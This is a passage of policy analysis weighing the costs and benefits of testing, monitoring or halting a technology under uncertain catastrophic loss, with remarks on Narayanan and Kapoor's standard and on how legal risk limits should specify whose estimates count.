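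The table also depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, testing is worthwhile throughout the range, and halting use becomes the doubtful option, with a benefit between $1 billion and $25 billion. People who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter standard, because they want policies that help even when the risk is negligible. Monitoring would meet that standard only if it had other benefits, such as catching fraud.

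A legal limit is less flexible than this calculation because it may require a yes or no answer regardless of the measure's cost. The law then has to specify whose estimates count and whether the median or the upper end must be below the limit. If lawmakers leave these choices until the estimates arrive, officials can pick the figure that supports the decision they already wanted.
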